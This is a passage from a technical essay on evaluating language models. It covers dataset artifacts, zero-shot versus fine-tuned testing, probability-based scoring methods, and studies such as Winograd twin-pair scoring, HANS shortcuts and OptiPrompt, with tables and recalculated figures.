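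Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave to each item's correct answer after each pass through the training data, and kept the third of the items for which this probability fluctuated most. RoBERTa scored 87.6 percent on the original Winograd sentences after training on this third of WinoGrande, 86.6 percent after training on a third chosen by AFLite, and 86.0 percent after training on all of it. The original set has only 273 sentences, so the improvement over training on everything is about four items. On a diagnostic set for natural language inference, the same method raised accuracy by just under two points, both for models trained on SNLI and for models trained on MultiNLI.

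These experiments may also explain why models learned nothing from the filtered WinoGrande items. Training failed completely when Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the items with the largest fluctuations and these made up less than a quarter of the data. Replacing some of them with easy items made training work again, but lowered accuracy on the original Winograd sentences. AFLite removes the easiest items, so it may have removed the ones RoBERTa needed to start learning.

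Schwartz and Stanovsky cite both papers and agree that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization, but they object to relying on it to remove them all.

### From repairing the data to questioning the training set

In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues propose that each time models solve a benchmark, researchers should build a new version, using the best current models to write and filter the wrong answers. They expected that a future model might solve HellaSwag itself only by exploiting spurious patterns. Each version protects mainly against cues that models could detect when it was built, but later models are tested on the same items.

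The alternative is to leave the cues in the data but not train the model on them. A stylistic quirk in machine-written endings helps a model only if it has learned that such endings are wrong, which it can easily learn from a large training set from the same source. BERT needed only 64 SWAG examples to beat the best earlier model, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Zellers and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly learned the peculiarities of the dataset during fine-tuning. Among other remedies, Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore recommend replacing large-scale fine-tuning with zero-shot or few-shot methods.

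Researchers still use the filtered datasets, and they no longer test only fine-tuned models on them. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a few-shot score of 87.5 percent for GPT-4 on WinoGrande. HellaSwag still appears in reports on models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025).

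## The argument for testing without task training, and how it is done

The argument for testing models on a dataset without training them on it has three steps:

1. Nobody can remove every unintended regularity from a dataset.
2. A model learns the regularities of a particular dataset by training on it.
3. Researchers should therefore not train a model on the dataset they use to test it.

The cues remain in the test items, but a model with no exposure to the training set hasn't learned which answers they go with. In the earlier example, a model would score 68 percent by treating the cue word as a sign of contradiction and 32 percent by treating it as a sign of the opposite. A model with no information about the dataset has no basis for choosing between these rules, and would average 50 percent if it picked one at random. This doesn't hold if the word's ordinary meaning points to the right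 label, as "not" might.

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups proposed versions of the argument for testing without task training, with different aims and different ideas about what should replace the training set.

### Finding out what pretraining taught

In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) wanted to know which kinds of reasoning a model learns just from predicting words. A fine-tuned model's score doesn't show this, because the model may have learned the task either in pretraining or from the task's training examples. They therefore called zero-shot testing their "purest" setup. They cite earlier studies of grammar, from 2016 and 2019, that also tested models this way. Elazar and colleagues later built a zero-shot test for Winograd sentences for much the same reason.

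This concern applies even to a training set without artifacts. A model could learn the intended skill from that set, and its score would then reveal little about pretraining.

### Test-only benchmarks

Linzen's argument is the closest to the three steps above. He doubts that anyone will ever build a benchmark without unintended regularities, and warns that fine-tuning on a benchmark may reveal its regularities to the model. He therefore calls for "test-only benchmarks".

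Linzen's proposal differs slightly from zero-shot testing because it assumes that a pretrained model still has to learn what the task is. Linzen wants the model to learn this from a separate dataset, and wants the evaluation to favor models that need little instruction. Researchers use HANS this way when they test models trained on MultiNLI.

The separate dataset has its own cues, and the benchmark may share them. A model trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, for example, could still benefit from the habits of people who write one hypothesis for each label. The two datasets therefore have to be created by different processes. Linzen's other recommendations would help, since he wants experts to write the test items and make them hard to solve with rules that ignore how language works.

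He also thinks the usual comparison with people is unfair. The annotators who scored 89.8 percent on SuperGLUE had to rely on their general understanding of language, whereas a fine-tuned model may have seen hundreds of thousands of examples from the same source as the test. He suggests giving people the same exposure to a dataset's quirks, which he calls "an entertaining though somewhat cruel experiment".

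### Large models and narrow training sets

Brown and colleagues give three reasons for testing GPT-3 without fine-tuning. First, collecting thousands of labelled examples for every new task is expensive. Second, people can usually do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples. Third, they write that the potential to exploit spurious correlations, or shortcuts, grows with the expressiveness of the model, meaning the range of patterns it can represent, and with "the narrowness of the training distribution". Developers usually create both conditions, since they make a model large so that it can absorb a great deal of general text, and then fine-tune it on a small and uniform dataset.

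*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) uses the same two factors to argue for few-shot testing of a model about three times the size of GPT-3.

Brown and colleagues support the claim with earlier work, including papers by Gururangan and colleagues and by Niven and Kao. They didn't fine-tune GPT-3, so their own experiments don't test the claim. They add that zero-shot testing avoids spurious correlations "unless they occur very broadly across the large corpus of pre-training data".

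*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) applies the argument to images. It presents CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images with text. CLIP can classify pictures without training on ImageNet, the standard dataset for this task, so it should not be able to exploit patterns that exist only in ImageNet. Models usually lose accuracy when they are tested on pictures from sources other than ImageNet, and zero-shot CLIP models reduced this gap by up to 75 percent. This fits the argument, but CLIP's training data also differed from that of the other models, so the comparison can't establish that skipping ImageNet training caused the smaller gap.

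### Large test sets instead of large training sets

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing a dataset can't remove all its spurious correlations, so they turn to zero-shot and few-shot testing. They note that some models already match people on certain tasks after a few dozen examples, and suggest dropping large-scale fine-tuning where the best models are close to human scores. They are less sure about tasks such as summarization and dialogue, because predicting words may not teach all the skills these require.

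If nobody needs a large training set, dataset makers can spend their money on test items. More test items make the scores more precise and give researchers more cases in which a suspected cue does not predict the correct answer.

Schwartz and Stanovsky name two limitations of their proposal. A model may pick up spurious correlations from the few examples it sees, or may have already learned some in pretraining. They expect the examples to have less influence if these appear only in the prompt and the model's weights don't change. But Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that models also tend to use shortcuts in the prompt's examples, and that larger models are more likely to do so. The bets in *Inverse Scaling* are an example. Leaving out the examples solves this problem, but the model may still use spurious correlations it learned in pretraining.

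### Turning probabilities into answers

Without fine-tuning, a model has no layer that scores the labels, but it can assign probabilities to words, and researchers can turn these into an answer in several ways.

**Comparing words at a blank.** This suits models like BERT, which fill in missing words. To test knowledge of sizes, a researcher can give the model "A cat is *blank* than a mouse" and compare "larger" with "smaller". If the model gives K candidate words the scores s₁ to s_K, the probability of candidate k among them is

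p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

The model's answer is the candidate with the highest probability. Each candidate has to be a single token, a word or piece of a word in the model's fixed vocabulary.

**Adding up log-probabilities.** GPT-3 and similar models read from left to right and can score an answer of any length. If x is the question and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_ℓ, then

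log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁).

The model's answer is the option with the highest sum. GPT-2 can't use the text after a blank to fill it, so *Life after BERT* puts each candidate into the sentence and compares the log-probabilities of the complete sentences.

**Dividing by length.** Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each come to 0.0625, less than a single token with a probability of 0.2. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives

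(1/ℓ) · log P(y | x),

which is −0.69 for the long answer and −1.61 for the short one, so the long answer now wins. Brown and colleagues used this for most of their multiple-choice tasks. Other researchers divide by the number of characters.

**Subtracting the answer's own probability.** Some answers are unlikely simply because people rarely use those words. To correct for this, a researcher also measures how probable the answer is after a neutral text d, such as "the answer is:", and computes

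log P(y | x) − log P(y | d).

This measures how much more likely the question makes the answer.

The researcher can also ask the question without answer options and compare the model's reply with the right answer, either by exact match or by how many words the two share. The model then can't use cues in the wrong options, but a correct reply in unexpected words may get no credit.

### One question, three different answers

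*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains why the subtraction can be necessary. A language model divides its probability among all possible strings, including different ways of saying the same thing. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the option is written as "U.S. of A.", it gives "Canada" the higher probability. The model still gives a high probability to the right country, but most of it goes to more common names that are not among the options.

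In one example, from the CommonsenseQA dataset, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a cup, a coffee cup, a puddle and a whirlpool bath. Most people would think of a bathtub, which isn't listed. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Option | Tokens | Probability after the question | Probability after "the answer is:" | Log-probability | Per token | After subtraction |
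|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | **−6.91** | −6.91 | −0.69 |
| Puddle | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | −7.82 | −7.82 | 0.69 |
| Coffee cup | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −8.52 | **−4.26** | −0.69 |
| Whirlpool bath | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | −9.21 | −4.61 | **4.61** |

The summed log-probability gives the cup as the answer, the score per token gives the coffee cup, and the subtraction gives the whirlpool bath, because the question makes that answer 100 times as likely. The model and its probabilities are the same in all three cases, so a wrong answer here may reflect only the researcher's choice of scoring method.

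Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on real data. The table gives their results for the largest version of GPT-3, in percent. The "without the question" column shows how often the right option is the most probable after the neutral text alone.

| Dataset | Without the question | Summed | Per token | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
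| OpenBookQA (science) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, the choice of method changes the score by almost 25 points. Subtraction gave the best or joint best result for this model on 10 of the 16 test sets compared.

To check their explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items in COPA. In one item, the model chooses whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the reversed version, it compares how likely "the bar closed" is after each reason. The model scores the same words both times, so different wordings no longer compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the reason's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed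 at about −12 in the reversed one.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that this competition is the main reason the simpler methods do worse. The results for COPA as a whole support this less clearly than the example. If competition were lowering the summed scores, reversing the items should raise them, but scores rose for only four of the eight models. The largest model's score fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent. They suspect that the reversed sentences are less natural, which could hide an improvement.

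### No method is best for every dataset

Subtraction does badly on HellaSwag. Holtzman and colleagues think this is because the machine-written wrong endings are often strange in themselves. A model can reject such an ending without considering how well it fits the beginning, but subtraction removes the information that the ending is strange. They give a similar explanation for ARC-Easy, where many right answers are stock phrases that are likely even without the question.

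The highest score is therefore not necessarily the best measure of the intended ability. If the task is to judge what follows from a situation, the strangeness of a wrong ending is a shortcut cue. A method that ignores this cue gives a lower score, but perhaps a more accurate measure of that ability.

*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, also found that the best method depends on the dataset. Subtraction gave the highest accuracy for two thirds of the models on one dataset, while dividing by the number of characters did so for 87 percent of them on another. *OLMES* recommends a fixed method for each dataset so that results from different papers can be compared. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) likewise divides by characters for HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and three other benchmarks, and uses subtraction for CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and the harder part of ARC.

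Researchers often use labelled items to make these choices. Brown and colleagues used subtraction on three datasets because it improved development-set results. Talmor and colleagues tried several wordings for each task and kept the one with the highest average zero-shot accuracy. Strictly speaking, this is a small amount of training on the task. But choosing among four methods conveys at most two bits of information, far too little to teach a model hundreds of word cues. The choice can still favor a method that benefits from one large cue, such as the strange endings in HellaSwag.

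### What has to be true for the score to measure ability

Moving from a zero-shot score to a claim about a model's ability requires three conditions.

Zero-shot testing requires that the model has not already trained on the dataset. The model may have seen the training items, or even the test items, during pretraining. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark overlaps from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in place.

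Zero-shot testing assumes that the model understands what the test asks for. Brown and colleagues admit that such testing can be "unfairly hard", even for people. For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-meter dash has to guess what it should contain. They therefore consider one-shot testing, and only sometimes zero-shot testing, the fairest comparison with people. Crowdworkers usually get an example too.

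**General knowledge must not give away the answer.** A model can use a cue without training on the dataset if the cue makes sense from general knowledge. For example, a pretrained model may know that a campaign is not sentient, and so could answer the SPR dataset's item about one without reading the premise.

A model is likely to score too high if it has seen the dataset or can use such a cue, and too low if it misunderstands the task. Both errors can affect the same score, and they may partly cancel out.

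### When a model fails because of the wording

LAMBADA shows how much a test's format can matter. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 got 76.2 percent right zero-shot. The score rose to 86.4 percent when Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as sentences with a blank at the end and put several solved ones in the prompt. With only one solved example, it was 72.5 percent, lower than with none. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model needs several examples to recognize the pattern.

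Small changes in a question can also affect the results. *Life after BERT* tested four sizes of GPT-2 on whether "not" or "really" belongs in sentences like "It was *blank* sane, it was really insane", and then asked for the same judgment in other ways. The table shows the results in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Wording | Base | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence with "not" or "really" | 53.3 | 52.8 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
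| "It was really insane. Was it sane?" | 51.6 | 58.2 | 55.6 | 61.4 |
| "Was it really sane?" | 50.2 | 54 | 50.2 | 54.4 |
| Does one sentence entail the other? | 49.8 | 50.2 | 50 | 50.6 |
| Are the two sentences synonyms? | 59.6 | 50.2 | 46.8 | 48.4 |

No wording is best for all four models, and no model does well with any of them. With the original sentence, the smallest model scores below every model except the medium one, but it would rank first by a wide margin if the researchers asked only about synonyms. Comparing models on a single wording can therefore be misleading.

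Talmor and colleagues take good zero-shot performance to show that a model has the skill being tested. They accept that poor performance proves little, because the model may have the skill but be confused by the sentence.

### Training briefly and reading the learning curve

They address this by giving the model a little training and measuring how quickly it improves. A model that already has the skill should need only a few examples to learn the wording, while a model without it should need many. In most cases they trained on 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, and plotted accuracy against the number of examples. For fill-in-the-blank tasks, they kept the model's internal representations fixed and trained only the small network that turns them into word predictions.

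They summarize each curve by its highest point and by an average weighted toward small training sets. Suppose the weights for four training sizes, from smallest to largest, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that scores 85, 88, 90 and 90 percent has a weighted average of 87.4, while one that scores 50, 55, 70 and 90 percent has an average of 59.5. Both end at 90 percent, but the model with the higher average probably had more relevant knowledge before training on the task.

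As the inoculation experiments suggested, training on even a few examples brings back the risk of shortcuts. Talmor and colleagues therefore take several precautions:

- The training and test items differ. In the task about ages, the models trained on ages from 43 to 120 and had to compare ages from 15 to 38. In the task about sizes, they trained on animals and had to compare other objects.
- A baseline without pretraining, apart from ready-made vectors for single words, gets the same training.
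- In one control, nearly all the language is missing. The model sees only "24 *blank* 55" and has to learn that "blah" stands for "older" and "ya" for "younger". If it learns this as quickly as the normal task, it is not relying on what it knows about language.
- In another control, nonsense words replace only the important words, such as "than".

The table gives the results, in percent, for the larger version of RoBERTa on six of the eight tasks. The other two have answers several tokens long, which require a new layer to score, so a zero-shot test was impossible.

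| Example, with the right answer in italics | Guessing | Zero-shot | Best after training | Baseline, best after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 21-year-old is *younger* than a 35-year-old | 50 | 98 | 100 | 79 |
| An airplane is *larger* than a house | 50 | 84 | 91 | 74 |
| It was *not* hot, it was really cold | 50 | 75 | 91 | 80 |
| A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of *vehicle* | 33 | 45 | 56 | 47 |
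| A chicken *never* has horns | 20 | 14 | 55 | 56 |
| Of a 23-, a 38- and a 31-year-old, the *second* is oldest | 33 | 29 | 49 | 48 |

RoBERTa could compare two ages before any training on the task. On the chicken task, it improved by 41 points with training, but the baseline did just as well, so the improvement probably came from the training examples. In their summary, Talmor and colleagues list the chicken task among RoBERTa's successes. This contradicts their results, and they probably meant the age task.

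The controls also distinguish between models with the same final score. A version of BERT that had learned to predict whole words rather than pieces rose from 70 to 100 percent on the age task after training, matching RoBERTa's final score. Removing the language lowered RoBERTa's weighted average by 51 points, but this BERT's by only 15. This BERT had apparently learned much of the task during the brief training.

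### What RoBERTa's success with ages shows

Talmor and colleagues found that RoBERTa's 98 percent reflected only a narrow skill. RoBERTa got 76 percent right when the sentences gave birth years instead of ages. When the researchers put numbers typical of ages into the sentence about birth years, so that one person was born in the year 21 and the other in the year 35, it got only 12 percent right. It seems to have treated the numbers as ages and ignored the rest of the sentence. When the researchers put birth years into the sentence about ages, it always answered "older".

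The size comparison task has similar exceptions. RoBERTa ranked most everyday objects correctly but ranked a table, a house, an airplane and a city as larger than the sun.

These models had no training set from which to learn a shortcut. They still got high scores with rules that work for typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, which is how Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut. A good zero-shot score therefore does not prove a skill unless the researcher also varies the items.

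Failures are just as hard to interpret. *Life after BERT* repeated the tests with 29 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Without task training, none did substantially better than a simple baseline at finding the oldest of three people, but after fine-tuning most were right nearly every time. The paper takes the zero-shot failure as a sign that predicting words doesn't teach this skill. But the models may have already had the skill and only needed practice with the awkward wording, or they may have learned a rule that works only for this sentence pattern. The high score after fine-tuning fits all three explanations. In the original experiments, RoBERTa did no better than the baseline on this task even with thousands of training examples. That counts against a hidden skill in that model, although its representations stayed fixed during training.

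## Comparisons of the same model with and without task training

If models pick up a dataset's cues by training on it, a model without that training should depend on them less. Researchers can check this by testing the same model with and without the training. A higher score after training may come from cues, but the model may also have learned what it is supposed to do in the task, or the ability the test's makers wanted to measure. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the two scores alone.

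### Twin sentences scored as pairs

Elazar and colleagues used Winograd sentences and their twins to compare the same model with and without task training. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. They used group scoring, which gives credit for a pair only if the model gets both sentences right, similar to the consistency measure for contrast sets. Random guessing scores 50 percent on single sentences and 25 percent on pairs.

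They trained the larger version of RoBERTa on WinoGrande and looked for remaining cues with two baselines that make the sentences nonsensical. One deletes both candidates from the text ("doesn't fit into because it is too large"). The other keeps only the part with the pronoun ("because it is too large"). In both cases the model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The table gives the percentage of single sentences that the trained model got right and, after the slash, the percentage of pairs.

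| Test items | Full sentence | Candidates deleted | Part with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd set | 89.7 / 79.4 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 64.9 / 33.9 |
| The same, without items that people had found too easy to guess | 89.5 / 79.1 | 58.1 / 34.4 | 59.9 / 25.0 |
| WinoGrande development set | 71.5 / 58.5 | 53.1 / 31.1 | 53.1 / 22.3 |

The original set clearly contains cues. In one item, Sam has broken his ankles and is walking with crutches, and "they" should be unnecessary in a month or so. The word "unnecessary" suits crutches better than ankles, regardless of the rest of the sentence. WinoGrande, which AFLite filtered, seems to contain fewer such cues.

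These figures exclude sentences without a twin. The model got 78.3 percent right on the whole WinoGrande development set, which implies about 84 percent on the excluded sentences. Those sentences are therefore easier, and some may contain cues that a twin would have cancelled.

### The same model without training

To test models zero-shot, Elazar and colleagues needed a format that works without a trained answer layer. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and put a blank where the twin sentences differ, so the model compares "large" and "small" at the end of "because the trophy is too *blank*" and of "because the suitcase is too *blank*". They did not put the blank in place of the pronoun because a model's vocabulary may split "suitcase" into "suit" and "case", and the number of blanks would then reveal which candidate belongs there. Their format works only if the twins differ by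 a single word that is also a single token, which excludes many pairs.

On WinoGrande, RoBERTa without task training got 54.86 percent of single sentences and 12.50 percent of pairs right, compared with 71.49 and 58.45 percent with training. None of the six models reached 25 percent on pairs without task training. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models "perform randomly" without it, and that most of the apparent progress on Winograd sentences came from training on them.

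### Why 12.5 percent is not a random score

A model that guesses gets 25 percent of the pairs right, twice as many as RoBERTa did. A model that always prefers "large" gets one sentence right in every pair, so it scores 50 percent on single sentences and 0 percent on pairs. A low pair score can therefore come from a preference for certain words.

The two reported scores are enough to check this. If s is the share of single sentences a model gets right and g the share of pairs, then the share of pairs with both answers wrong is

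1 + g − 2s.

For RoBERTa this is 1 + 0.125 − 1.097, or about 0.028. The percentages fit a set of 144 pairs, although Elazar and colleagues give the number of usable sentences as 354, which would make 177 pairs. With 144 pairs, the scores of the six models correspond to these counts:

| Model | Both right | Both wrong | Same word chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 16 | 7 | 121 |
| BERT, larger | 18 | 2 | 124 |
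| RoBERTa, smaller | 21 | 3 | 120 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 18 | 4 | 122 |
| ALBERT, smallest | 11 | 3 | 130 |
| ALBERT, largest | 30 | 5 | 109 |
| Guessing, on average | 36 | 36 | 72 |

The larger RoBERTa chose the same word for both twins in 122 of the 144 pairs. In the other 22 pairs, it matched the words to the correct twins 18 times. Guessing would get at least 18 right only about 0.2 percent of the time. The largest ALBERT was correct in 30 of 35 such pairs. These models strongly favor certain words, but they also have some sensitivity to the meaning of the sentence, which group scoring mostly hides.

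A fairer score would ignore the model's preference for "large" or "small". For each pair, a researcher could check whether "large" becomes more probable relative to "small" when the sentence contains "the trophy" instead of "the suitcase". This is similar to subtracting an answer's own probability. A model with no relevant knowledge would pass about half the time.

The results on the original Winograd set also contradict the claim of random performance. Without task training, the largest ALBERT got 57.61 percent of these pairs right, and the larger RoBERTa got 47.83 percent. According to the formula, neither model got both sentences wrong in any pair.

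Elazar and colleagues give these results less weight because the set contains cues. But after they removed the items that people had found easy to guess, ALBERT still got 54.8 percent of the pairs right. On the remaining items, the nonsense baselines got only 34.4 and 25.0 percent, even though they used a model trained on WinoGrande. The kind of cues these baselines detect therefore explains only part of ALBERT's score. Memorization may also contribute, because several websites reprint the sentence about the trophy.

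### What the training added

The trained and untrained WinoGrande scores come from different selections of pairs and different formats. Elazar and colleagues also ran a closer comparison by training RoBERTa on WinoGrande sentences in the new format. The model got 70.06 percent of single sentences and 64.97 percent of pairs right. A model trained and tested in the original format got 66.10 and 55.93 percent on the same selection of sentences, so the new format isn't harder to learn.

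The scores in the new format fit 177 pairs, with 115 both right, 44 both wrong and 18 with the same word chosen twice. The pair score is the share of pairs in which the model chooses different words, multiplied by how often it then has them the right way round:

- Without training: 22/144 × 18/22, or 15 percent × 82 percent, which gives 12.5 percent.
- With training: 159/177 × 115/159, or 90 percent × 72 percent, which gives 65 percent.

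The whole gain comes from the first factor. If both twins are in the training set, each of the two words is right equally often, so training discourages a preference for either one. This is closer to learning the format than to learning a shortcut or new facts about the world. However, the 22 pairs that the untrained model told apart were probably the easiest, so training may also have improved its judgment on the rest.

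Elazar and colleagues also trained models on increasing numbers of WinoGrande items in the original format. The largest ALBERT model got 17 percent of pairs right without training, 53 percent after 2,000 items, and only 64 percent after 16,000. RoBERTa stayed below 20 percent up to 4,000 items and reached 52 percent at 10,000.

Elazar and colleagues argue that a training set can't teach common sense because there are too many facts to cover. For example, a model might learn from a training item that a steel property was harder than a wooden one. This could help with a test item in which a steel ball crashes through a table, but it wouldn't teach the model anything about styrofoam. The argument is plausible, but it counts against their conclusion that models acquired most of the ability in fine-tuning. If 2,000 items can't supply the necessary facts, ALBERT's rise of 36 points must have depended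 heavily on what it had learned before fine-tuning. They mention this explanation but leave it to future work.

All six models date from 2018 or 2019, and GPT-4's few-shot score on WinoGrande is far above their zero-shot scores, so these results can't be used to judge later models.

### When training lowers the score on a challenge set

If training teaches a shortcut, a model's score should rise on ordinary items and fall on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in three tasks.

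The researchers put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, as in "The managers near the scientist resigned? *Blank*, the scientist resigned." The larger RoBERTa fills the blank with "yes" (entailment), "maybe" (neutral) or "no" (contradiction). This format works without task training, so they could test the model first and then fine-tune it in the same format, without adding a new answer layer.

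The challenge set for the model trained on MultiNLI was HANS. For SNLI it was the Scramble Test, which has pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The third task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Its challenge set, PAWS, has pairs with the same words in a different order, such as a question about who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama and one with the names swapped. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first four rows and F1 for the last two. Training used 512 examples per label.

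| Test | Without training | After training | After training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |
| Quora questions | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |

These results are strong evidence that training on the task created or greatly strengthened a shortcut. On the HANS items for the overlap rule, accuracy rose to 100 percent where the rule gives the right answer and fell below 10 percent where it gives the wrong one. Learning the format can't explain why the challenge scores fell, since the format stayed the same. A general loss of ability can't explain it either, since the ordinary scores rose by more than 30 points.

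The result holds under several changes. With three other wordings, the HANS score fell from between 61 and 62 percent to between 53 and 56 percent. It also fell for a smaller RoBERTa and two versions of BERT, all of which ended at about 50 percent. When Utama and colleagues varied the number of passes through the same training examples, the HANS score dropped early and then leveled off. The number of different examples seems to matter more than the number of training steps.

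Still, a model can avoid a shortcut without having much of the intended ability. Before task training, RoBERTa scored only 12.6 points above chance on HANS, compared with 4.8 points afterward. It also got only about half of MultiNLI right before training, where guessing would get a third right.

The last column shows that some of the damage is avoidable. Utama and colleagues added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

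loss = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_task is the usual error on the training examples, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor α rises during training, so the task counts for more toward the end. With the penalty, the model kept 5.4 of the 7.8 points it would otherwise have lost on HANS, but lost 1.6 points on MultiNLI. Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently overwritten something useful from pretraining.

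### How few examples are enough

Shortcuts can appear with far less training. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, trained the same model in the same format on 16 examples per label, or 48 in all. After training on MultiNLI, it correctly answered 98.7 percent of the HANS items where the overlap rules work and 7.4 percent of those where they fail. After training on SNLI, the figures were 91.3 and 31.7 percent.

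The model trained on MultiNLI still labeled about 90 percent of the entailed HANS items as entailed after their words were shuffled, so it made little use of word order.

Kavumba and colleagues tested the model only after task training. Its average of about 53 percent is well below the 62.6 percent that Utama and colleagues report for the model without task training, although details of the scoring may differ.

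The 48 examples probably didn't teach the overlap rule directly. The rule applies to so few of MultiNLI's training pairs that a sample of 48 would contain 0.3 of them on average. More likely, the model learned a looser link between shared words and entailment, or already had a tendency that a little training brought out. Either way, testing with only a few training examples does not reliably prevent shortcuts.

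The number of examples mattered more for another type of cue. Earlier work had found that a model could solve some items in COPA, the test of causes and effects, from the answers alone. With 16 training examples, RoBERTa got 77.0 percent of these items right and 77.4 percent of the others, so it seems not to have used the cues. With 100 examples, it got 84.6 percent of these items right and 80.0 percent of the others. Cues that are spread over many words may take more data to learn.

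Kavumba and colleagues also separated out COPA items that a model could solve with the words of the answers shuffled. With eight examples, RoBERTa scored 83.0 percent on these items and 55.7 percent on the others. But shuffled answers still contain most of the relevant words, so the solvable items may just be easier.

Their results for MultiNLI's hypothesis cues are doubtful for a different reason. They report that RoBERTa got 90.1 percent of MultiNLI right from the hypothesis alone, more than the larger BERT scored with both sentences. This suggests an error in the experiment, and the subsets they built from it are not reliable. Their figure for SNLI, 71.9 percent, agrees with other studies.

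### Training only the prompt

Training can have this effect without changing the model's weights. A model's score on LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, was intended as a lower limit on the facts it knows, because a better wording might bring out more. Other researchers then used additional facts to search for better wordings.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, extended this approach with a method called OptiPrompt. It replaces the words of the prompt with a few vectors, which need not correspond to real words, and adjusts them on 800 known facts for each type of question while BERT's weights stay fixed. With five vectors of 768 numbers each, training changes only 3,840 numbers per type of question. The smaller BERT's score rose from 31.1 percent with handwritten prompts to 48.6 percent with the best version of OptiPrompt.

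Although none of the training facts were in LAMA, many of the facts follow patterns that make answers easier to guess. Learning where Dante was born shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born, but in one type of question, 72 percent of the right answers are "Antarctica". In another, any organization with "football" in its name is likely to be a member of FIFA. A Naive Bayes classifier trained on these facts, without any language model, got 24.6 percent of LAMA right.

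Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts could pick up such patterns by training them on a BERT with random weights, which contains no factual knowledge. OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced correct answers, mostly by making the network give the most common answer. This control works like the random labels that researchers use with probing classifiers.

They then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if the Naive Bayes classifier or a BERT with some or all of its weights randomized could predict it after training on the same facts. The table gives accuracies in percent.

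| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Chosen from mined and paraphrased wordings | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Search over real words (AutoPrompt) | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Trained vectors (OptiPrompt) | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt beat handwritten prompts by 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the training facts, but the handwritten prompts also seem to have missed some facts BERT had already learned. AutoPrompt gained 27 points on easy facts and only 2 on hard ones. For questions about what position a person held, its prompt made BERT answer "bishop" every time.

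The division is imperfect, since a better classifier might use the training set to predict some of the hard facts too. But it gives a more accurate picture of BERT's knowledge than either total score, because the zero-shot score is probably too low and the trained score too high.

### Training on the test set on purpose

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use the difference between a model's scores with and without task training to examine benchmarks instead of models. The benchmarks contain questions about images and videos. As in other partial-input tests, they withhold part of each item, giving a language model, Qwen2-7B, the questions and answer options without the images or videos.

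The method, called the Test-set Stress-Test, has four steps:

1. Test the model on all the questions without training.
2. Split the questions at random into five parts.
3. Train the model on four parts, with the right answers, and test it on the fifth. Repeat this until each part has served as the test once.
4. Subtract the first score from the second.

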